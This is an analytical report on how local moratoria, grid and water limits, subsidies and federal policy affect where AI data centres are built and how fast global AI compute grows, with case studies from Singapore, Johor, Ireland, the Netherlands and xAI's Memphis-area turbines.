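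The audit is convincing on moratoriums, but it leaves out the permit pause in Texas, which was still in force at the time. It also leaves out most of the ways opponents stop projects. Of the 16 projects that Relae counted in the third quarter, local governments formally refused seven, developers withdrew five, and zoning bans ended four. An audit of moratoriums would miss at least the 12 that were refused or withdrawn.

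Its focus on 2027 also leaves out most of any damage. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data centre can take more than four years from buying the land to opening. Opponents usually win early in that period, before construction starts, so the projects they stopped in 2026 would mostly have opened around 2028 to 2030. Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 could stay the same while the supply of sites for later years shrank.

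A shortage of sites should appear first in construction starts. Starts fell 28%, from a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.4 GW in the third, just as cancellations surged. But the third-quarter total was still 55% higher than a year earlier, and another 4.6 GW started in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's figure, so if a few campuses start a month earlier or later, a slump can appear or disappear.

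Nine states have governors or governors-elect who have imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview calculates that these states hold 41% of planned American capacity. The winners of November's elections have not yet carried out their promises, so the starts recorded so far do not reflect most of the effect.

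## Do blocked projects move elsewhere?

A cancelled data centre lowers the world's AI compute only if nobody builds the same capacity somewhere else. Most American cancellations date from 2026, and a replacement takes about two years to build, so it is too early to say what will replace them. Singapore, the Netherlands and Ireland restricted data centres between 2019 and 2021, so some of the effects are now visible.

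### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 without passing a law or announcing a policy. Developers found they could no longer get permits, and officials first acknowledged the pause in late 2020, according to a history of it on the news site BeBeez. The communications ministry, MCI (2024), later told parliament that the government had wanted time to study how an industry that uses so much electricity and water could grow sustainably.

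Singapore's pause did not affect projects that already had approval. JLL, a property consultancy, lists a Google data centre that opened in August 2022 and a Meta one due in 2023. The government began allowing new projects again in January 2022, but much more selectively (Data Center Dynamics, *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions*). It awarded 80 MW to four operators in a first round. It provisionally awarded another 200 MW in August 2026 (EDB, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026). Singapore had been adding about 150 MW a year before the pause (iTnews Asia, *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*), so the two rounds together equal less than two years of growth at that rate.

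Much of the growth went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the border. The table shows the capacity running in each place. The 2021 figures come from a minister's answer in Leader of the Opposition's *Steps to Reduce Carbon Footprint of Data Centres in Singapore* (2022) for Singapore and from Fortune (2025) for Johor. The 2025 figures come from DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from the property consultancy Knight Frank, as reported in EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026).

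| | Singapore | Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1,000 MW | about 10 MW |
| July 2025 | about 1,000 MW | 487 MW |
| July 2026 | 1,118 MW | 1,110 MW |

The Singapore ministry now responsible for the industry gave a higher figure in February 2026, putting total capacity at more than 1.4 GW (MDDI, 2026). This figure may include cooling and other overheads, which the figures in the table leave out.

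At its old rate of 150 MW a year, Singapore would have added about 750 MW between 2021 and 2026. Instead it added 120 to 400 MW, depending on whose count is right, so it fell short by 350 to 630 MW. Johor added 1,100 MW over the same period, so the two together grew faster than Singapore's old rate.

The pause did not cause all of Johor's growth. The AI boom raised demand everywhere, and Johor's cheap land and power would have attracted some of these projects anyway. Its campuses are typically 200 or 300 MW, which would have been hard to fit in crowded Singapore. Still, the pause probably did not reduce the region's capacity for long. By mid-2025 Johor had as much capacity running as Singapore used to add in three years, and Singapore's last approved projects had kept opening while Johor's first campuses were being built. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre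 build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Johor's gain from the pause at $35 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the investors.

DC Byte expects Singapore to keep financial services, high-security cloud computing and anything that depends on fast links between many networks. It thinks the clusters that train AI models are more likely to leave because they use so much energy.

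### Restrictions follow the data centres

Johor began imposing its own limits within a few years. In April 2024 it set up a committee of 20 state and federal agencies to vet each proposal's water and electricity use. The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* reports that operators of the 19 data centres now running asked for 73 million litres of water a day and got approval for 21 million. Late in 2025 the state banned the two categories of data centre that need the most water, up to 50 million litres a day each. Residents of southern Johor then held what AsiaOne describes as the country's first protests against a data centre complex.

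Moving to Malaysia has also become more expensive. Knight Frank estimates that higher electricity tariffs raise the annual power bill of a 50 MW data centre by up to 120 million ringgit (about $29 million). That is around 5% of what a site that size could earn by renting out AI chips, so the increase is unlikely to put off an AI company.

Malaysia's federal government has rationed power in AI's favour. In February 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said officials had stopped all new applications for data centres unrelated to AI, while approvals were easier for projects that brought AI development (Newswav's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centres to ease power strain*). A limit like this could increase AI compute by leaving more electricity for it. But the federal government does not control water. In Malaysiakini's *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*,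 the investment minister complains that state governments promise water to developers without working out how much they have.

None of this has stopped construction so far. JLL expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold to 7 GW if developers build everything they have planned. They probably won't, given that Malaysia's energy regulator suspects some applications are speculative. The country's data centres were also using less than half the electricity they had said they would need (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*).

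Developers are already looking beyond Malaysia. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that interest in Thailand was growing. The Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, had 8 MW running in mid-2025, and developers planned more than 450 MW. DC Byte compares Batam to Johor three years earlier.

### The halt around Dublin

Ireland restricted grid connections instead of construction. In November 2021 its utility regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to connect a data centre only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said this was not a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry argues in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were strict enough to amount to one. The grid operator, EirGrid, told the industry it would offer no new connections in the Dublin region until 2028.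 It switched to a "case-by-case" assessment after the head of the state's investment agency intervened, according to Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*. In practice, the halt lasted until December 2025.

Data centres' electricity use nearly doubled during those four years. These figures are from CSO, Ireland's statistics office:

| Year | Data centres' electricity use | Increase on the year before | Share of national use |
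|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 982 GWh (32%) | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 1,261 GWh (31%) | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 1,066 GWh (20%) | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 634 GWh (10%) | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 690 GWh (10%) | 23% |

The main reason is that EirGrid kept connecting projects that were already in the pipeline, as RTÉ reported when the halt began. The yearly increase did not fall much until 2024, when it dropped to about half of its 2022 level. CRU cites an EirGrid forecast that contracts signed before the new policy will alone raise data centres' use from 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 14.6 in 2034. The starting figure was too high by the statistics office's count, but the forecast implies growth of about 5% a year, far slower than that of AI capacity worldwide, which more than doubles each year.

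Ireland's limit was harder to get around than most American ones because the authorities also blocked on-site power. Companies that could not get a grid connection tried to run data centres on gas from the national network, and the state stopped those gas connections in 2022. The law firm Matheson notes in *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) that data centres with no grid connection that run mainly on their own fossil-fuel plants are still against national policy.

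It is less clear where the lost growth went. The industry group Digital Infrastructure Ireland said in 2024 that the curbs were driving investment to other European countries. It cited more than €7 billion of new Microsoft projects in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and about €1.2 billion of Google projects in Belgium and Norway (The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries, says industry group* (2024)). Companies that could not build in Ireland clearly had other places to build, but the list doesn't show that any particular project would otherwise have gone to Dublin. Both companies were expanding worldwide at the time, and the group wanted the curbs lifted.

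The policy that replaced the halt in December 2025 requires developers of new data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly the same as megawatts) or more to provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most the data centre could draw from the grid. The data centre cannot open until this equipment is ready, and the equipment must sell into the wholesale market, so it adds to the country's supply. Within six years of opening, 80% of the data centre's annual electricity must come from new Irish renewable projects.

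Ireland eased the halt largely for economic reasons. The environment minister, Darragh O'Brien, has compared the importance of data centres to Ireland with that of carmaking to Germany, according to The Journal's *New York has temporarily stopped building data centres*. A market survey used by the regulator suggested that the new policy could bring 5.8 GW of extra data centre demand over about 15 years. ESRI (2026), an Irish research institute, notes that this nearly equals the country's record peak demand of 6.02 GW. EirGrid expects to take 7.5 to 18 months to make a connection offer. Opponents have challenged the policy in the High Court on climate grounds, and McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP* warns that developers who apply before the case is settled do so at their own risk.

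### Amsterdam and the Netherlands

On 12 July 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer halted new data centres without warning. The industry put the area's capacity at 771 MW, up nearly 20% in a year, though Data Center Dynamics' *Amsterdam pauses data center building* notes that the figure included Google and Microsoft sites well north of the city. The halt was easy to avoid. According to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers*, it lasted a year, exempted pending permits and did not apply in nearby towns such as Almere and Haarlem.

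In 2020 both municipalities let building resume within a power budget. Data Centre Magazine's *Amsterdam's data centre industry resumes activity* gives Haarlemmermeer's budget as 750 MVA up to 2030 and its expected growth as 70 MVA a year. Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* puts the budget at 550 MVA. If the budget covers only new capacity, either figure would allow at least seven years of growth at the expected rate, so the budget would have had little effect for most of the decade.

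The rules later became stricter and spread to the rest of the country. In February 2022 the national government stopped new hyperscale data centres for nine months but exempted a large one Facebook had planned in Zeewolde (Dutch News' *Dutch call a halt to new massive data centres* (2022)). Since January 2024 a lasting ban has applied to new sites of 70 MW or more, or larger than 10 hectares. TeleGeography lists parts of two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, as the exceptions. Amsterdam has banned new and expanded data centres from 2025 until at least 2030.

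A 70 MW site with as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2 would hold about 83,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what OpenAI's Abilene site holds. The Dutch ban therefore allows mid-sized AI data centres in much of the country, but the largest ones have to be built in the north or abroad.

### Moving the power plant: xAI in Memphis and Southaven

There is little documentary evidence of one American county accepting a project that another had refused. Companies rarely say that one site replaces another, and trackers of cancelled projects list those that opponents stopped without recording what the same companies built next. Tucson's Project Blue is the best-documented case of a developer getting around a refusal, but the project stayed on the same land, and its opening has slipped by at least a year.

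Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, predicted after New York's pause that data centres would "just move to the states with more favorable regulations" (Higgins, in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). Construction starts were still well above the previous year's level when cancellations surged. This is consistent with his prediction, but starts might have been even higher without the cancellations.

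A company can also move only the part of a project that causes the legal trouble. xAI kept the computers of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and put the gas turbines that power them across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In the summer of 2025 it brought in 27 turbines, which stayed on the trailers that delivered them. State officials wrote to the company that it could run them without an air permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile" (Rozier, *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*).

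The federal Environmental Protection Agency later ruled that turbines of this kind do need permits. Earthjustice, one of the legal groups opposing xAI, has published thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks after that ruling. Mississippi then issued a permit for 41 turbines, and on 9 April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two local groups appealed against it (NAACP (2026)). Five days later the NAACP sued xAI in federal court for running the 27 turbines without a permit. On 6 May it asked the court to shut them down while the case continued, according to Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven, NAACP Argues*.

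The plaintiffs say the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which might make them the largest industrial source in the Memphis area (Development Docket's *NAACP Sues xAI Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines Powering Memphis-Area Data Center* (2026)). That estimate of potential emissions is nearly seven times the level at which ordinary turbines need a full review before construction. The area already fails national smog standards. Pollution from Southaven can drift back into Memphis, so although xAI's move across the state line changed which officials would decide, the same people would probably still breathe the exhaust.

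The fines are too small to discourage this. The lawsuit seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026), or about $45 million for a full year. The Law Reporters' *NAACP Sues Musk's xAI, Alleging Illegal Operation of Gas Turbines in Mississippi* (2026) puts xAI's investment in Southaven at more than $20 billion. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt xAI far more than a fine, because its expensive chips would lose part of their power supply.

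### Splitting one training run across many sites

Training is easier to move than most computing because no customer is waiting for a reply. Even a chatbot can run far from its users, and the work that must stay in a particular place is mostly subject to data laws or needs very fast responses, as some financial services do. The chips used for training usually have to be together because they constantly exchange data with each other.

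Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* designs a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable. Each site is next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Epoch AI found no American gas plant with much more than 800 MW to spare, so no single location could supply the whole run.

Every site would hold a complete copy of the model. In each training step, the sites would divide a batch of text in proportion to their computing power, and each would calculate how the model should change to predict its share better. The sites would then combine their results over the cable and make the same update to every copy. Only the results have to travel long distances in this method, which developers call *data parallelism*.

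The example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It would learn from 2,000 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step of a 100-day run can last about 4.8 seconds. If the exchange at each step takes less than a quarter of a second, it lengthens the run by at most 5%, or five days. Light travels through 4,800 km of fibre in only 24 milliseconds, but the volume of data is a harder problem. To finish the exchange in about 220 milliseconds, each link must carry 6 petabits per second in both directions, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

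Even so, the network would cost only about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for the switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, even without counting the roughly $150 billion of servers. Nvidia has already trained a much smaller model, with 340 billion parameters, across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling much, though it expects companies to prefer large single sites while they can get them. Splitting a training run across sites adds links that can fail and makes the run harder to manage. A future training method that needed more communication might not work across distant sites.

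The study deals with a shortage of electricity, but splitting a training run across sites helps much less against political refusals. A company would need land, permits and willing neighbours at 23 sites instead of one, and permission to lay cable through many states. Each site would be far above the 25 MW limits that Ohio towns adopted in November, and above the 50 MW threshold of New York's pause.

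The company also could not get under a 25 MW limit by using more, smaller sites, at least with this design. By the study's figures, a 25 MW site would hold about 130 server racks that could together send 3.7 petabits per second. Each site in the ring must send 12 petabits per second, six to each neighbour, so the smallest workable site would be around 80 MW. A smaller model would need less bandwidth, and small sites could still run finished models for users.

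### How much could other countries take?

Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF argues that moratoria push data centres overseas. Other countries can easily absorb the projects that one American county turns away, but most of the places that have taken such projects so far are small compared with the American build-out. Johor, the fastest-growing of them, added roughly 620 MW between July 2025 and July 2026. Staying on trend would take 24 to 41 GW of new AI capacity worldwide in a year, about 40 to 65 times what Johor added. Texas accounts for about 30 GW of the American capacity due to open by 2030, four times what Johor would have if developers completed all their plans there.

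Other countries have delays too. JLL estimates that 57% of data centre projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, and it lists residents' objections, grid connections and equipment among the causes.

The Gulf states have offered sites as large as those in the United States. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5 GW campus. This shows that a company can find a gigawatt of power outside the United States, but the announcement came before most of the American refusals, so it is not an example of a blocked project moving abroad.

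Export controls and the risk of war hold back a larger move to the Gulf. American chips need an export licence to go there, so the US government can limit how much compute the region gets. Keith Ooi, who runs Knight Frank's Malaysian business, says tensions in the Middle East are making data centre operators review where they build. He has an interest in steering them to Malaysia, but a company about to put tens of billions of dollars of chips in one place has good reason to worry about safety there.

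## Do subsidies and national policy outweigh local refusals?

While some counties turn data centres away, at least 36 states offer tax breaks for building them (Angelo, 2026, *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center*). The federal government is also trying to speed up permits and has offered some of its own land. But a tax break doesn't let a developer build where a county board has refused to rezone the site, and federal agencies have little say over private land.

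### What the public pays

The largest subsidy is usually an exemption from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and other hardware. Servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and owners replace them about every five years, so the exemption is worth much more to an AI company than to a business that mostly needs a building. In Texas, a company that buys $1 billion of servers and electrical equipment for a campus avoids $62.5 million in state tax, according to National Law Review.

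Most states badly underestimated the cost of their data center tax breaks. The recent figures for Georgia, Ohio and Texas come from a 2026 study by Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, which AutoInformed summarises. Virginia's comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The early estimate for Virginia comes from Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*, and the one for Ohio comes from WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks*.

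| State | Early estimate of yearly cost | Recent estimate of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $0.33 billion (first projection for 2026) | $2.5 billion (2026) |
| Virginia | $1.5 million (2008) | $1.9 billion (2025) |
| Ohio | $130–136 million | $1.6 billion (2025) |
| Texas | $7 million (2014–15) | $1.3 billion (2026) |

Together these four states give up about $7.3 billion a year. The national total is higher but unknown, because 14 states with exemptions do not publish full figures.

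Local governments often reduce property tax as well. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a typical three-building complex near Atlanta that would owe $33.6 million, of which local governments waive $5.9 million. Good Jobs First estimates that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, will receive tax breaks worth $8.2 billion over several decades. Other places provide financing, such as Clarksville's bonds and the Indiana state loan for the pipeline to Lebanon. Such financing costs the public little if the borrowers repay.

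### Meta's Hyperion campus

The exemption for Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, may be worth $3.3 billion. Angelo takes this estimate from Sherwood News, which multiplied about $35 billion of GPU spending by the combined state and local sales tax rate of 9.56%. Meta was planning slightly more than 2 GW at the time, so the public would give up about $1.6 million per megawatt. According to the tax research group ITEP, Meta has to create only 500 full-time jobs by 2035 to get the maximum tax breaks. At that minimum, the exemption would come to $6.6 million per job.

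This covers only the first set of chips, but the exemption lasts 20 years, Fortune (2026) reports, so it would also apply to their replacements. In July 2026 Meta enlarged the plan to 5 GW, at a cost of more than $50 billion. At the same spending per gigawatt, the GPUs alone would cost about $87 billion, so the announced price presumably excludes most of them. The tax forgone on the first set of GPUs for the enlarged plan would be more than $8 billion.

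Hyperion is an extreme case. Virginia's exemption cost about $207,000 for each of its 9,395 data centre jobs in fiscal 2025. Georgia's auditors estimate a cost of only $42,646 per job, but they subtract the new tax revenue, and more than 80% of the jobs they count are in construction.

### More compute, or the same compute elsewhere?

Angelo puts companies' spending on AI data centres in 2026 at nearly $700 billion, so the four states' $7.3 billion is about 1% of the total. The discount at a subsidised site is larger. In fiscal 2025, operators in Virginia reported $48.6 billion of investment and $1.94 billion of tax savings, so the exemption reduced their costs by about 4%.

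Subsidies add very little to total AI compute. If every state ended its exemption and companies kept their budgets fixed, they would buy roughly 4% less compute. AI compute grows by that much in about two weeks at the current rate of 2.6-fold a year.

Subsidies and national policy have more influence on where companies build, though state estimates of how much differ widely. Virginia's legislative auditor estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's data centre tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. A University of Georgia institute, working for Georgia's state auditor, estimated 30% for data centres in Georgia. Neither could observe what companies would have done without the exemption.

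Whether the exemption pays for itself depends on which of these percentages is right. Using 90%, Virginia's tax department calculates that, on two years of investment, state and local governments would have been $1.25 billion worse off without the exemption. With Georgia's 30%, the same method puts them $3.9 billion better off without it. To break even, the exemption has to attract about three quarters of the investment. Most of the gain also goes to local governments through property tax, while the state collects only about half of what the exemption costs.

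Even if the 90% figure is right, it is weak evidence about total compute. Virginia's auditor attributed the exemption's influence to competition between states, so much of that investment would have gone to another state with a similar offer. If all states withdrew their exemptions together, none would lose much investment.

Opening sooner is also worth more to AI companies than avoiding the tax. At Texas's rate, a 1 GW site with $20 billion of equipment would owe $1.25 billion, or about six weeks of revenue from renting out its chips. A company would pay that to open two months sooner, so a county that approves projects quickly has more to offer than a state with a generous exemption and years of delays.

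### States are withdrawing the tax breaks

The table shows the main changes since the start of 2026. Its sources are Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026), Leddy's *States diverge on data center tax incentives*, The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech* and Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026).

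| State | Change |
|---|---|
| Ohio | Governor stopped new applications after May |
| Illinois | Governor paused new agreements from 1 July |
| Arizona | Three-year halt to new exemption certificates |
| Washington | No exemption for replacement servers from 1 July |
| Massachusetts | Governor held off accepting applications |
| New Jersey | Legislators moved to cancel the last $250 million of tax credits |
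| Virginia | Kept the exemption but added a tax on data centres' electricity |

TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026) cites an estimate that repealing these exemptions could raise equipment costs by 7% or more. Ohio has not repealed its exemption, although the article claims it has. A bill to stop new exemptions there from October 2027 had its first Senate hearing only in mid-November. Kentucky expanded its exemption in 2025.

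Virginia's new tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until June 2028, and the state can collect at most $600 million a year. A site that drew 1 GW all year would pay about $96 million, or around 1% of its revenue from renting out chips. The tax therefore gives companies little reason to leave, while recovering up to a third of what the exemption costs.

Texas may go furthest. On 9 November, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect signed on to a bill to repeal the exemption, written by Joan Huffman, a Republican who chairs the Senate's finance committee. She argues that a project that makes sense in Texas should not need a subsidy, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*. Her bill would end the exemption even for the 138 data centres that already have it, while a rival House bill would let them keep it until it expires. The Data Center Coalition, the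 industry's trade group, told senators that full repeal would endanger Texas's position as the top market for new construction.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, disputes that these exemptions are subsidies. The usual argument is that a sales tax should fall on consumers, and that taxing a business's equipment taxes the final product twice. This is a reasonable view of how to design a sales tax, but repeal would cost a data centre the same whether or not the exemption is called a subsidy.

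### What Washington has done to speed building

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres, including those on federal land (Executive Order 14318). Tran notes that the administration's AI Action Plan also calls for more hyperscale data centres. The Energy Department has selected four of its sites for possible private projects. A company is seeking about 9,000 acres of federal land in Utah for a nuclear-powered complex, according to KVNF's opinion column *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026).

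The column also describes how a developer tried to use federal land to get past local opposition in Boulder City, Nevada. In May 2026 the city's planning commission recommended rejecting its data centre on city land. In June the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages most federal land in the West, let the company build one on nearby federal land in place of a planned solar farm. The bureau did no new environmental review, treating the data centre as substantially the same project as the solar farm. An appeals board in the Interior Department halted the approval in September, and in October the decision went back to the bureau for review. The project could still go ahead, but using federal land has so far not saved the developer any time.

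The federal energy commission, FERC, is trying to shorten the wait for grid connections. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider rules for connecting users above 20 MW to interstate transmission lines, according to FERC's summary. In December FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to rewrite its rules for data centres sited beside power plants (BCLP, *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*). In June 2026 FERC sent orders to six regional grid operators, which had to respond on five areas of reform by 17 August (Linklaters).

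FERC's efforts could help most where paperwork causes the delay. But they cannot produce transformers or turbines, and most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority.

### Can Washington overrule a county?

Federal law overrides conflicting state and local law, but no current federal law gives Washington control over zoning for data centres on private land. An executive order can speed up a federal permit but cannot force a county to grant a rezoning.

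| Decision | Federal power over it |
|---|---|
| Zoning on private land | None under current law |
| Zoning on federal land | Federal decisions generally prevail, though state environmental rules may still apply |
| Interstate transmission and wholesale power | FERC sets the rules, except for most of Texas |
| Retail electricity service, and where power plants go | Mostly up to the states |
| Air permits | Federal law sets minimum standards; states issue most permits and can often be stricter |
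| Water from a city utility | Very little |

Congress could probably limit local zoning of data centres. In 1996 it barred local governments from using zoning to shut out mobile phone service, though they still decide where most towers go. Congress could not order county officials to carry out a federal approval scheme, because the Supreme Court has held that it may not commandeer state and local governments. Even on federal land, a developer could still need water, roads or power lines from the community that rejected it.

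No bill close to passing would overrule local zoning. Saxena (2026), in *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*, reports that an AT&T executive wants federal permitting rules that override those of all 50 states. A Commerce Department agency has explored guidance for states, but it would be voluntary. A bipartisan permitting bill cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on 9 November, but its main provision on data centres would make them pay for the transmission upgrades they need.

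States have much more power over cities and counties than the federal government does, because local zoning authority comes from the state. But Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to override local bans as they have overridden local limits on housing, because data centres are so unpopular. In Ohio, Republican senator George Lang has raised the possibility of ending the tax exemption for data-centre equipment in exchange for an end to local moratoria. Developers might well accept, since a 6% tax on equipment would almost never stop a project, as a moratorium can. But legislators would have to defend the deal to voters who had just backed limits in nearly every local vote.

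Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* reports that at least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bills to ban data centres on federal land. Nevada senator Catherine Cortez Masto, who is due to chair the Senate's energy committee, is working on such a bill. President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

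### The proposed national moratorium

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would halt data centre construction nationwide. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to one rack. AI racks use far more than that, so almost no AI data centre would be exempt.

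Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction may not "commence or proceed", so work already under way would have to stop. The ban also covers upgrades, which would keep owners from replacing old chips with more efficient ones. It would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them as safe before release;
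- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres do not raise utility bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the approval of affected communities.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act has little chance of passing soon. The Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber (WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). The House version, introduced on 24 June, had nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

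Sanders presents the data center moratorium as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill's findings are almost entirely about AI and hardly mention electricity or water. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Ocasio-Cortez also mentions surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

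Data centres are a practical target for people who want to slow AI itself, because a gigawatt campus takes years to plan and is visible from space, whereas outsiders may never learn of a training run. Congress could enforce a halt to construction before anyone agrees on how to test whether a model is safe.

Opponents of the proposed US halt on new data centers expect construction to move abroad. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026), a summary from a technology show, predicts that investment would go to Canada and Australia. It also notes that the AI executives quoted in the bill supported a pause only if other countries joined.

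The export ban partly addresses this, because neither country could buy American AI hardware for the purpose without passing similar laws. The ban would have to cover chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to other countries, and it could not stop China from using its own chips. Still, a halt could reduce the world's AI compute if the export ban were effective. Otherwise, it would push much of the construction overseas.

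Another objection is that controlling where data centers are built is a crude way to govern AI. A halt to construction would block useful and dangerous applications alike, and companies could still train new models on the millions of chips already running. This objection is strongest against local refusals, because a developer may satisfy a county board by paying for its own power and using no water, without making its models any safer. It is weaker against the national bill, which would also require the government to review AI products directly. But the bill combines so many demands that a town worried about electricity costs would have to wait for Congress to settle how to share the wealth from AI.

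### Election money

The industry and its allies spent far more on the 2026 elections than opponents of data centres did, but much of the money went to other issues. Tran reports that Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI companies and investors, had raised $125 million by April for candidates who favour rapid AI development. A rival network funded by Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, had spent millions on candidates who emphasise AI safety. Both groups campaigned mostly on innovation, regulation and competition with other countries.

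Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one donor in a single election cycle, according to Capital B. Republicans still lost both houses of Congress. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to state legislative races.

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, although companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance. That figure comes from one side, but even if the true ratio were 10 to 1, the industry got very little for its money.

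Opponents of data centres also spent money on elections. In Alabama, the League of Conservation Voters paid for $300,000 of digital ads that targeted Rhett Marques, a Republican who supports data centres, and blamed the facilities for higher bills. He lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, but Republicans lost seats across the country that year, so he might have lost even without the ads.

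The industry has done better with legislators than with voters. In 2023, utilities, Microsoft and a technology council hired 59 lobbyists to push for Wisconsin's sales-tax exemption for data centers, according to Isthmus' *How Wisconsin's data center tax break came to be*. Legislators put the exemption into a 14-item budget amendment, and the governor signed the budget days later. By October 2026, both candidates for governor wanted to repeal the exemption.

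In Virginia, the Data Center Coalition donated more than $400,000 between 2024 and 2026, and a group it set up spent at least $700,000 on digital marketing in one year. Together, these sums are less than 0.1% of what the exemption saves the industry each year. Legislators who kept the exemption may have been influenced more by fear of losing investment than by donations. They also ordered a study of whether the industry should pay the state more, with recommendations due by 15 December 2026.

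## Which limit comes first, and how much would wider restrictions slow compute growth?

Refusing data centres land, power or water lowers the world's AI compute only if companies run out of usable sites before they run out of chips or money. In late 2026 the tightest limit worldwide is probably memory chips, with electricity close behind. The largest buyers can still raise money, though they now depend on lenders. Refused permits will matter more for data centres due to open around 2028 to 2030 than for those opening now.

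### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chipmakers join the two in a step called packaging, so a memory shortage delays finished chips even when processors are plentiful. The IEA reported in 2026 that such a shortage had developed within six months, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

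Memory costs have already changed the hyperscalers' budgets. In July Amazon raised its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mainly blamed higher memory costs, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Much of the extra $20 billion therefore covers higher prices for the same chips. Jassy also said that even $220 billion would not give Amazon enough capacity to meet the year's demand.

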